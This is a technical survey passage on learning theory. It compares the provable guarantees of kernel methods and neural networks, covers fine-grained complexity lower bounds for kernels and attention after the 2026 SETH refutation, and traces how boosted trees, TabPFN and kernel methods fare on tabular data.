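Theorists combined the two kinds of guarantee for some networks in 2026. In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that a fully connected network with smooth units, trained by gradient descent or SGD, can learn at the minimax rate. They showed that the network's predictions stay close to those of its neural tangent kernel, then applied the known theorem for kernels. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach.

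The width still has to be very large. In a standard case where the rate is n^(−1/2), the width must grow as d n^2.5 for gradient descent and d n³ for SGD. With ten inputs and 1,000 examples, that is about 300 million and 10 billion units per layer, not counting constants and a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The minimax rate is for problems that suit the kernel, so the theorem guarantees only that the network does as well as the kernel method.

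Kohler and his co-authors instead designed a network to suit the proof. They randomly remove most of its connections before training, start the output weights at zero, and choose each step size by checking how much the training loss falls. For functions of d inputs with s derivatives, the network's error falls at the minimax rate n^(−2s/(2s + d)), up to logarithmic factors. The rate improves if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. The proof again approximates the network by a linear function of its weights. They also cite a 2024 proof by Drews and Kohler that gradient descent can make a deep network universally consistent.

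These results cover the function that the algorithm returns, which Schmidt-Hieber's theorem does not. But for general smooth functions, they often match guarantees that kernel methods already had. To prove an advantage for networks, theorists had to track how the features change during training.

### Targets that SGD provably learns

Researchers have made steady progress since 2022 in proving guarantees for neural networks that learn simple target functions. That year, Alexandru Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi analysed polynomials that depend on only a few hidden directions among d inputs. Their algorithm takes one large gradient step on the network's inner weights and then fits the outer weights. It needs about d² examples whatever the polynomial's degree, provided that the quadratic part involves all the hidden directions. For a degree-four polynomial with 1,000 inputs, that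 is about a million examples, while a fixed kernel needs about d⁴, or a trillion.

In 2023 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz asked which targets SGD can learn in stages. *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) describes their setting as training one layer at a time, with a new example for every step. Take the target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each of the d inputs is +1 or −1. At first only x₁ affects the gradient noticeably. Once some units respond to x₁, a small weight on x₂ helps them fit x₁x₂, and x₃ follows in the same way. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that SGD needs only about d steps for a target like this, and proved a version for normally distributed inputs. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such intermediate stages, and they predicted about d² steps for it. A fixed kernel needs about d³ examples for either target.

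Reusing examples can reduce the number SGD needs. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, SGD that uses each example once needs about d² examples, as described earlier. In 2024 Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu proved that a modified SGD that reuses examples can learn any polynomial that depends on one hidden direction from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A second step on the same example brings the square of its label into the gradient. The square of x₁³ − 3x₁ has a quadratic part, which makes the direction much easier to find.

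These guarantees cover networks that do learn features, but they assume shallow networks, specially arranged training, and inputs with a simple known distribution. The networks used in practice for language and photographs satisfy none of these assumptions.

### Average cases in place of worst cases

In 2026, Simon and colleagues proposed a programme they call "learning mechanics", in which theorists would make accurate predictions of what typically happens during training that experiments can test. These predictions would replace bounds that hold for every possible dataset as the goal of theory. The formula for the junk features is a small example. It gives the average error for one kind of data, whereas a worst-case bound would have to allow for much worse data and would not show the second descent.

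Their best practical example concerns the learning rate. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again. Theorists studied how the weights and learning rates should scale with width so that an infinitely wide network still learns features. With the resulting rules, known as maximal update parametrisation, the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical sizes.

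*Quick paper review*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper it reviews makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be useful. The reviewer thinks most of the research explains things people already knew, and that even the learning-rate rules could have come from experiments or simple toy models. The engineers the reviewer had spoken to did not find this kind of theory useful for large language models. A commenter replied that the theory had struggled because it neglected the structure of data. The reviewer agreed that the random-label experiment shows structure matters, but doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful in practice.

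A more sympathetic post, *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, also identifies data as the missing part. It describes functions of one hidden direction as the closest thing so far to a theory of data. It also suggests trying to predict how fast a model's loss falls as the model grows, a demanding test because that rate depends on the data, the network and the training algorithm together.

I find the proposal sensible as science, but a prediction that is usually right is not a guarantee.

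### The guarantees compared

The table compares kernel methods that use a fixed kernel with neural networks.

| Guarantee | Kernel methods | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches the best fit | Yes, in polynomial time, if the loss is convex | Proved for very wide networks, mostly ones whose features barely change |
| Error approaches the best possible as n grows | Yes, with a Gaussian kernel and a suitable penalty | Proved for specially designed networks trained by gradient descent |
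| Useful error bound from the training data | Yes, if the margin is wide; no, if the method fits noisy labels exactly | About five or six times too high on MNIST; little better than guessing for GPT-2 Small |
| Minimax rate on smooth functions | Yes, if the function is smooth enough to suit the kernel | Proved in 2026 for very wide or specially designed networks |
| Fast rate when the output depends on a few hidden directions | No, for kernels that treat all directions alike | Proved for SGD on simple targets with idealised inputs |
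| Fast rate on compositions of simple functions | No for wavelets, a comparable fixed-feature method | Proved for sparse networks that nearly minimise the training loss, which SGD may not find |
| Error bound from a held-out test set | Yes | Yes, and equally tight |

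## Whether the quadratic cost can be avoided, 2017 to 2026

Kernel methods provably reach the best fit in polynomial time, but the proof leaves open which power of n they need. The direct method described earlier takes on the order of n³ operations. Since the input is only a list of n examples, another algorithm might need far fewer. If such an algorithm exists, exact kernel methods fell behind partly because nobody found it in time.

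Faster linear algebra can partly reduce the cost. Solving n linear equations takes no more time, up to constant factors, than multiplying two n-by-n matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best exponent for multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. In theory, this reduces the time to solve the equations from n³ to about n^2.25. The proof that nothing faster exists covers matrices with arbitrary entries, but n short vectors determine all n² entries of a kernel matrix, so a faster method might avoid the matrix altogether.

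Theorists study whether a quadratic cost can be avoided using fine-grained complexity, which distinguishes polynomial running times by their exponents. They show that a faster algorithm for one problem would give a faster algorithm for another, which people have tried for decades to speed up. NP-hardness is too coarse for this question, because it only separates problems with polynomial-time algorithms from those that probably have none.

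### Lower bounds for kernels and networks

Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) applied this approach to machine learning in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*. They assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". Trying every setting takes about 2^N steps. According to SETH, for every δ > 0 there is a clause length k at which no algorithm solves the problem in 2^((1−δ)N) steps.

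The table gives the resulting lower bounds for a Gaussian kernel and n training examples, where the number of inputs per example grows slightly faster than log n.

| Task | Accuracy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal objective value of a hard-margin SVM without the constant b | relative error that shrinks faster than exp(−(log n)²) | about n² |
| Sum of the coefficients in kernel ridge regression, with λ = 0 and every output equal to 1 | the same | about n² |
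| Sum of the eigenvalues in kernel principal component analysis | the same | about n² |
| Lowest loss of a two-layer network with about n hidden units and fixed inner weights | relative error of 1/(4n) | about n² |
| Gradient of a two-layer network's loss over all n examples, with m hidden units | exact | about nm |

"About n²" means that no algorithm takes n^1.99 operations, or any other fixed power below 2, on every dataset.

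### From a formula to a pair of vectors

The proofs connect satisfiability to these tasks through the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list has an inner product of zero with some vector in the second. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps.

Zhou (2026) illustrates the connection in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* with a formula of three clauses:

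- x₁ or y₁
- not x₁ or y₂
- x₂ or not y₁

We split the variables into two halves and list every setting of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Making x₁ false and x₂ true satisfies the second and third clauses, so the vector is (1, 0, 0). Making y₁ true and y₂ false satisfies only the first, so the vector is (0, 1, 1). The inner product of these vectors is 0, so the two settings together satisfy the formula. If y₁ and y₂ are both false, the second vector is instead (1, 1, 0), and the inner product is 1 because neither setting satisfies the first clause.

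With N variables, each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors. An algorithm that found orthogonal pairs in about n^1.9 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which would contradict SETH.

### Finding a close pair with three support vector machines

For the kernel results, Backurs and colleagues start from a related problem. Given two lists A and B of n binary vectors, it asks whether some vector in A differs from some vector in B in fewer than t positions. An SVM solver can answer this:

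1. Label every vector in A as +1, train an SVM on A alone, and record the optimal value of its objective.
2. Do the same for B, with the label −1.
3. Train an SVM on both lists together, with the same labels.
4. Subtract the first two values from the third.

The kernel is exp(−100 log n × D), where D is the squared distance. For binary vectors, D is the number of positions in which they differ.

The case of one vector in each list shows why the method works. The first and second SVMs each minimise ½α² subject to α ≥ 1, so each has an optimal value of ½. Let k be the kernel between the two vectors. By symmetry, both coefficients in the third problem must be at least 1/(1 − k), and the optimal value is 1/(1 − k). Subtracting the first two optimal values from the third leaves k/(1 − k), which is almost exactly k when k is small.

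With n vectors in each list, the difference is roughly the sum of the kernel over all n² pairs of one vector from A and one from B. If no pair is close, the sum is at most n² × n^(−100t). A single close pair contributes at least n^(−100(t−1)), which is n⁹⁸ times that maximum. The approximation errors that the proof allows for are far too small to close this gap. Three training runs are therefore enough to determine whether any of the n² pairs is close, so a solver that took n^1.9 steps would detect a close pair equally fast.

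The other two kernel results use the same sum. In kernel ridge regression with λ = 0 and all outputs equal to 1, the coefficients add up to the sum of the entries of K⁻¹. For one vector in each list, that sum is 2/(1 + k) for the pair and 1 for each vector alone. Adding the two single-vector sums, subtracting the pair's sum and halving the result gives k/(1 + k), which is again close to k. Kernel principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation in feature space. Its eigenvalues add up to n minus 1/n times the sum of all the kernel matrix's entries, so their total gives the sum over pairs.

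### Worst cases and extreme accuracy

These theorems concern cases far from practice. With 1,000 vectors and t = 10, a close pair may change the SVM's objective only in about the 2,700th decimal place, while ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits. The kernel is also so narrow that two vectors differing in one position have a similarity of n^(−100). It therefore treats every example as unrelated to every other and would be useless for prediction. The results extend to other kernels that fall off exponentially, but the data are still logical puzzles encoded as vectors.

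Backurs and colleagues point out that their bounds do not rule out algorithms that are fast on well-behaved data, such as the Nyström method and random features. Their ridge regression theorem also sets the penalty λ to zero, whereas those methods rely on a positive λ. FALKON can therefore run in about n√n time without contradicting the lower bound.

The result for networks with fixed inner weights is harder to dismiss on grounds of accuracy, because an error of 1/(4n) is comparable to the sampling error on an easy problem. The training problem is convex, as it is for random features. But the theorem uses about as many hidden units as examples, and the earlier results on random features show that far fewer can be enough.

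The theorems are evidence that no exact solver could have made kernel methods fast on all data, but they don't show that kernel methods had to be slow at the accuracy people needed.

### Exact gradients and SGD

The bound for gradients has the shortest proof. Each training example is a vector a from one list, and each hidden unit's weights are a vector b from the other. The unit computes max(0, 1 − 2a·b), which is 1 if the vectors are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. If all the output weights are zero and all the examples have the same label, the network always predicts 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is the same number, g, for every example.

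The derivative for a unit's output weight is g times the number of examples orthogonal to that unit's vector. The sum of these derivatives is g times the total number of orthogonal pairs, so computing one exact gradient over the whole dataset solves the orthogonal vectors problem. Ordinary backpropagation takes time proportional to nm for a fixed number of inputs, so under the hypothesis no method can be much faster than handling each example separately.

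SGD avoids this cost by never computing the full gradient. It also avoids the kernel bounds because it isn't used to reach extreme accuracy. For a million examples, a tolerance of exp(−(log n)²) is about 10⁻⁸³, which SGD would take impractically long to reach. By Bottou and Bousquet's argument, the optimization error doesn't need to be far below the sampling error, which might be 10⁻⁶ here.

For exact computation, networks and kernel machines have similar lower bounds. One pass of SGD over the data takes about nm operations, which also grows as n² if the designer widens the network in proportion to the dataset. But the network needs memory only for its weights, and the designer can choose its width, whereas the size of the dataset determines the size of an exact kernel matrix.

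### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes SETH. For any fixed clause length, it solves satisfiability in

2^(O(N log log N / √log N))

steps, apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of N, so no δ in SETH survives. The weaker exponential time hypothesis, which says that clauses of length three require 2^(cN) steps for some c > 0, falls too. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model had found another such algorithm ten days earlier with no human input, as Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records.

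In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods using an example with three variables and two clauses, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses. Because the clauses share variable 2, we can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method replaces variable 2 in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) times variable 2 plus T times variable 3. Scoring the clauses arithmetically and summing over all settings gives 5 − 2T.

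At T = 1 the second clause involves only variable 3, so the problem splits and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so the line's value at T = 0 is 5, the correct count. The full method uses curves of much higher degree and values of T at which the formula splits into many small groups linked only by a few shared summaries.

None of this speeds up any task a computer could perform. Dias and Lima worked out the constants for the method that gives OpenAI's best bound. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the method's proven running time beats exhaustive search only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the same algorithm performs an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

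Even a practical satisfiability algorithm would not speed up kernel methods, because the reductions turn a fast kernel solver into a fast satisfiability solver, and nobody knows how to do the reverse. The refutation removed the stated reason for believing that fast exact kernel solvers don't exist, but it did not provide such a solver.

### Which lower bounds survive

The lower bounds can be based directly on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm finds orthogonal pairs among n vectors with c log n coordinates in n^(2−ε) time. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture remains open. The two network results in the table already start from the orthogonal vectors problem, so they hold if the conjecture does.

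The kernel results start from close pairs, but a short conversion connects the two problems. Suppose the vectors have d coordinates:

1. Add 2d coordinates to every vector. Put enough ones in the first d of them to give each vector in A exactly d ones in total, and use the last d in the same way for B. The inner products between the lists do not change.
2. Switch every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 in the vectors from B.

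A pair with inner product a·b now differs in exactly d + 2a·b positions. In the earlier example d is 3, so the orthogonal pair (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) differs in 3 positions, while (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) differ in 5. Finding a pair that differs in fewer than d + 1 positions is therefore the same as finding an orthogonal pair, so all five lower bounds still hold if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true.

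The best known algorithm does not refute that conjecture. It takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) time for vectors with c log n coordinates, so its advantage over checking all pairs disappears as c grows. Chukhin also proved, without assuming any unproven hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need almost n² gates when the number of coordinates is a large enough power of log n. But this result is weak evidence about ordinary programs, because such circuits need exponentially many gates just to compute whether the number of ones in their input is odd.

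Other support for the conjecture has weakened. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, used AI to refute the hyperclique hypothesis, which implied that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard when the vectors have a moderately large number of coordinates. Two more central hypotheses of fine-grained complexity, about finding three numbers that sum to zero and about shortest paths, were also refuted in autumn 2026.

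Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms need a fixed clause length. Satisfiability with clauses of any length may still take about 2^N steps, which is how Backurs and colleagues had informally described SETH. The split into two lists works for clauses of any length, with one coordinate per clause, so this hypothesis still supports the conjecture for vectors with many coordinates.

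The main replacement that Brunner and colleagues propose is too weak for this purpose. It excludes running times such as 2^(N^0.99) but allows 2^(0.95N), which is all that a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give. Zhou derives hardness from a hypothesis about specially constructed formulas, but it is newer, and researchers have had little time to try to refute it. Other papers, such as *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), now assume the conjecture itself. I still think the conjecture is probably true, but I am less confident than people would have been in 2017.

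### Attention also compares all pairs

Transformers also have a quadratic cost. In an attention layer, each token produces a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The output for a query is the average of all the values, with weights proportional to exp(q·k). This exponential is a valid kernel. A text of n tokens requires n² evaluations of it, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

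In attention, n is the number of tokens in one input, whereas in a kernel machine it is the number of training examples. Suppose a developer trains on a trillion tokens split into pieces of 1,000. Each attention computation scores a million pairs per piece, or 10¹⁵ pairs in one pass over the data, while comparing every token with every other would mean scoring 10²⁴. Attention takes no longer per input when the training set grows, as long as the inputs stay the same length.

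The lower bound for attention requires far less precision than the ones for kernels. Huang and Chen (2026) show in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* how one attention computation can find the largest inner product for every query. They multiply the queries by a large number and use the keys as the values. If two keys have inner products of 3 and 2 with a query and the multiplier is 10, the weighted average of these inner products is 2.99995, which rounds to the maximum. Because attention divides by the sum of the weights, the largest inner product dominates the average even if all the weights are tiny. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds, attention therefore takes nearly n² time in the worst case once the vectors' dimension grows with n, however slowly.

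Faster algorithms exist when the dimension d is fixed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Huang and Chen reduce the time to about n when d is 2 or 3, n^(4/3) when d is 4 or 5, and n^(3/2) when d is 6 or 7. A low-rank approximation also takes nearly linear time if the entries of the queries and keys are much smaller than √log n.

In practice, developers use FlashAttention, which computes the exact result with less memory but still scores every pair of tokens. Performer approximates the exponential with random features, much as Rahimi and Recht did for kernel machines. The new exact algorithms save little computation at the sizes that developers use. For vectors of dimension 64, a common choice, the running time grows as the number of tokens to the power 1.94. On 100,000 tokens, that would about halve the computation, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

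## Older methods hold out on tables of data, 2014 to 2026

After 2012, most practitioners working with tables such as medical records and loan applications used ensembles of decision trees rather than kernel methods or neural networks. In 2014 Manuel Fernández-Delgado and colleagues compared 179 methods on 121 classification datasets, most of them small. Random forests came first, and SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were close behind. In the same year Tianqi Chen released XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees, and boosting soon became the default.

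### Boosting decision trees

A decision tree splits the rows of a table by one column at a time, for example into patients over and under age 45, and predicts the average output in each final group. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose we want to predict four patients' yearly medical costs, in thousands of dollars, from their age and whether they smoke. We start by predicting the average cost, 9, for everyone. Each round then has three steps:

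1. Subtract the current predictions from the true costs.
2. Find the single split that best fits these errors.
3. Add half the average error in each group to that group's predictions.

| Patient | True cost | Start | After tree 1 (smoking) | After tree 2 (smoking) | After tree 3 (age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, non-smoker | 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 4.25 |
| 60, non-smoker | 6 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
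| 30, smoker | 12 | 9 | 11.5 | 12.75 | 11.75 |
| 60, smoker | 16 | 9 | 11.5 | 12.75 | 13.75 |
| Total squared error | | 116 | 41 | 22.25 | 10.25 |

The first two trees split by smoking because that removes the most error. By the third round, age explains more of the remaining error. Real programs use deeper trees and hundreds of rounds.

Trees, like networks, scale well. A program can sort each column once and then find the best split by going through the rows in order. For a million rows and 100 columns, this pass takes about 100 million steps, and the table fills only 0.8 GB at 8 bytes per entry. Boosted trees also lack a computational guarantee. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so the programs choose one split at a time, which may not produce the best tree.

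### Why networks did worse on tables

Many papers in the late 2010s introduced networks for tables and reported that they beat trees, but the results often did not hold on other datasets. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four networks more carefully. They used 45 real-world datasets, leaving out any that a linear model could nearly solve, and limited the training sets to 10,000 rows in the main experiments. They tried about 400 random settings per dataset, in a search that took 20,000 hours of computing.

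The trees did better than the networks at every tuning budget, and the networks generally took longer to train for each setting tried. Most of the gap remained on tables with only numerical columns, so categories such as occupation were not the main reason the networks did worse.

Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the numerical classification datasets to test three possible reasons why trees did better. One was that networks favour smooth functions. When they smoothed the training outputs, the trees became much less accurate while the networks hardly changed, so the networks had not been learning the irregular detail. A tree can represent a sudden jump, such as a change at retirement age, with one split.

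Useless columns also hurt simple networks more than trees. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the least important half of the columns. Removing such columns narrowed the accuracy gap between trees and simple networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

The third experiment rotated the data. With two columns, for example, a rotation might replace age and income with their sum and difference, suitably scaled. This keeps all the information, but the columns no longer have simple meanings. Networks now beat trees, reversing the earlier order. Training an ordinary fully connected network treats all directions alike, so the network gains nothing from columns that are individually meaningful. In 2004 Andrew Ng proved that any such method needs, in the worst case, a number of examples at least proportional to the number of irrelevant columns. A Gaussian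 kernel has the same weakness, as in the earlier problem with one useful input out of 1,000.

### TabPFN

Convolutions had given networks built-in knowledge of images, but nobody had an equally successful design for tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*, let a network learn from synthetic tables instead. Their method, TabPFN, works as follows:

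1. Draw a random causal graph, which specifies which variables influence which others.
2. Feed random noise into the graph and pass it along the arrows. Each arrow applies a random function, such as a small network or a decision tree.
3. Choose some of the variables as columns and another as the output, and repeat the process for each row.
4. Hide some of the outputs and train a transformer to predict them from the rest of the table.
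5. After about 100 million such tables, fix the transformer's weights.
6. For a real dataset, give the transformer the labelled rows and the new rows together. It predicts the missing outputs without any further training.

Steps 1 to 5 happen only once and took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards. The transformer represents each cell of the table separately and alternates between attention along rows and down columns.

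Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification datasets, it took 2.8 seconds on average and did better than boosted trees, SVMs and ordinary networks each tuned for four hours. It averaged 0.939 on a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, scored 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after tuning. This scale can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the training rows.

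TabPFN's main drawback was slow prediction. With 10,000 training rows and ten columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

### In what sense TabPFN is Bayesian

Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over possible explanations, called the prior, and updates it with data. TabPFN's prior is the program that generates the synthetic tables.

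A simple example shows why training on simulated data leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose we simulate two kinds of coin, equally common, that land heads 20% and 80% of the time. Among sequences that begin with two heads, the share that continue with a third is

(0.2³ + 0.8³) / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.76.

A network trained to predict the next toss minimizes its loss by answering 0.76 after two heads, the same answer Bayes' theorem gives. Two heads raise the probability of the 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.94, and averaging the two coins' rates of heads, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.76.

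Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* that, in general, the training loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones. The network's predictions therefore match the exact ones if it can represent them and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Müller and colleagues also trained a transformer on data drawn from a Gaussian process, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a pretrained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian answer in a simpler estimation problem.

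This guarantee is weaker than kernel ridge regression's, because training the transformer is a non-convex problem and real tables may not resemble the synthetic ones. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) asked whether the error of such a network must fall as the number of training examples, n, grows. The random part of the error vanishes if the influence of any one example shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the transformer's design ensures that it does. But the systematic part vanishes only if the predictions depend more and more on examples close to the new case, which the design doesn't guarantee. TabPFN therefore has no proof of consistency, unlike nearest-neighbour voting.

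### From a thousand rows to a million

TabPFN also brought back the computational burden that had limited kernel methods, because it takes the whole training set as its input and its attention compares every pair of training examples. The first version was therefore trained only on synthetic tables of up to about 1,000 rows. The table gives the limits reported in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the last of which is from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN.

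| Version | Released | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 (2,000 for up to 100,000 rows) |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

Users can exceed these limits at some risk to accuracy, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out. TabPFN-3 reached a million rows partly by compressing each row into a short list of numbers before comparing rows. The running time of TabPFN-3.5 still grows quadratically beyond about 128,000 rows.

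### The rankings in late 2026

The most widely used comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. It began with 16 methods, about 25 million training runs, and 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates (*TabArena*, 2025). At that point, the best networks already did about as well as boosted trees or better.

The table shows ratings that Prior Labs published in September 2026. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. "Tuned" methods average predictions made with several settings, and their times include the search for those settings. The times for pretrained transformers exclude pretraining.

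| Method | Type | Elo | Fitting time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | pretrained transformer, extra computation per dataset | 1910 | 2.0 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained transformer | 1866 | 1.8 |
| TabFM (Google) | pretrained transformer | 1780 | 17 |
| EXAONE-Tabular (LG) | pretrained transformer | 1747 | 1.9 |
| RealMLP, tuned | network trained on each dataset | 1474 | 2,951 |
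| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1352 | 693 |

By these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned LightGBM about 93% of the time. Prior Labs has an interest in the result, and some of TabArena's maintainers work there. The industry analysts AIMultiple ran a smaller test on 19 datasets, in which two rival models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, scored higher than TabPFN-3.5, but the differences among the top five were not significant. The evidence that pretrained transformers lead on tables of this size is much stronger than the evidence that any one of them is best.

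TabArena's datasets have at most 100,000 training rows, and its test rows are a random sample from the same table. *Beyond IID* (2026) used 142 datasets, including some with up to a million rows and some that test a method on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Pretrained transformers did well up to 100,000 rows, but tuned trees and ordinary networks beat them on larger tables and on new groups. TabPFN-3.5, released three months later, narrowed these gaps, but Prior Labs reports that tuned ordinary networks still score highest on large tables, on new groups and on predicting later data from earlier data.

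TabPFN has done less well on medical records. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method on only two tasks, and its median running time was 5.5 times as long. Most differences were within 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TabPFN because the best of the twelve methods was chosen for each task after seeing the results. But that method was an ensemble of trees every time, so a hospital that already uses one has little reason to switch.

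### A kernel method for large tables

Kernel methods also became competitive on tables once they could learn features. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), the preprint that introduced recursive feature machines, reported that these machines beat all 179 methods on the 121 datasets from 2014. On the datasets of Grinsztajn and colleagues, they generally beat trees and networks, using 3,600 hours of computing instead of 20,000.

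*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to larger tables. It fits a recursive feature machine to a sample of the rows, finds the direction along which the predictions change most, and splits the data at the median in that direction. It repeats this until each part has at most about 60,000 rows, then trains a separate recursive feature machine on each part.

A million rows need five rounds of splitting, which gives 32 parts of 31,250 rows. Each part's kernel matrix takes up only 7.8 GB, and solving all 32 systems directly takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic needed for the full matrix. Splitting also lets the method learn different features for different groups, which helps if, say, age matters more to the medical costs of smokers than of non-smokers.

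Two other changes deal with the rotation problem. xRFM can weight each column separately instead of mixing columns, and it can use kernels that add up the differences in each column instead of measuring straight-line distance.

On the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark, xRFM ranked first of 32 methods for regression and third for classification, and it clearly outperformed ordinary kernel ridge regression. On 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 rows, it ranked first for regression and second for classification. The TALENT comparison included TabPFN v2 but none of the stronger versions released since. Even so, a kernel method had beaten boosted trees on large tables, which fixed kernels had never done consistently.

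### Where people still choose Gaussian processes and regression

Gaussian processes remain useful when each example is expensive, as in a series of laboratory experiments. With 200 examples, solving the equations takes under 3 million operations, so the cubic cost hardly matters. The method also gives the variance of each prediction:

k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k,

where k without arguments is the list of similarities between x and the training inputs. In the first section's three-point problem, the prediction at x = 1 is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.28. At x = 5, far from the data, it is about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer can use such figures to choose the next experiment, looking for inputs where the prediction is either promising or very uncertain. This is called Bayesian optimisation.

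A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are only as good as its kernel and assumed noise, and a few data points aren't enough to check either. TabPFN also predicts a whole distribution, and people have begun using it for Bayesian optimisation.

Classical regression has a different advantage for the many researchers who want to estimate an effect instead of predicting an outcome. Suppose a hospital treats 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease and gives a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 40% of patients on the drug die, compared with 50% of those without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 5% and 10%. The drug reduces the risk in both groups, but overall 33 of the 100 patients on it die, compared with 18 of the 100 without it.

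A method that predicts deaths accurately can use the drug as a sign of severe illness, which doesn't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe it. A regression that adjusts for severity gives an estimate of the drug's effect, as a coefficient with a standard error. The estimate is valid only if the model is adequate and no omitted variable affects both treatment and survival. Accurate predictions on a test set don't show that the second condition holds.

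Researchers are adapting pretrained networks to causal questions. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) adds a correction to the networks' estimates of average treatment effects. Under suitable conditions, the uncertainty of the corrected estimate approaches the value given by classical large-sample theory.

### What counts as a large sample

Neural networks do not always win on tables, even when there are many examples. Boosted trees could already handle millions of rows in 2014. They took just as little computation to train on photographs, but networks beat them badly there because a single pixel means very little. To win, a method therefore had to suit the data as well as handle a large sample.

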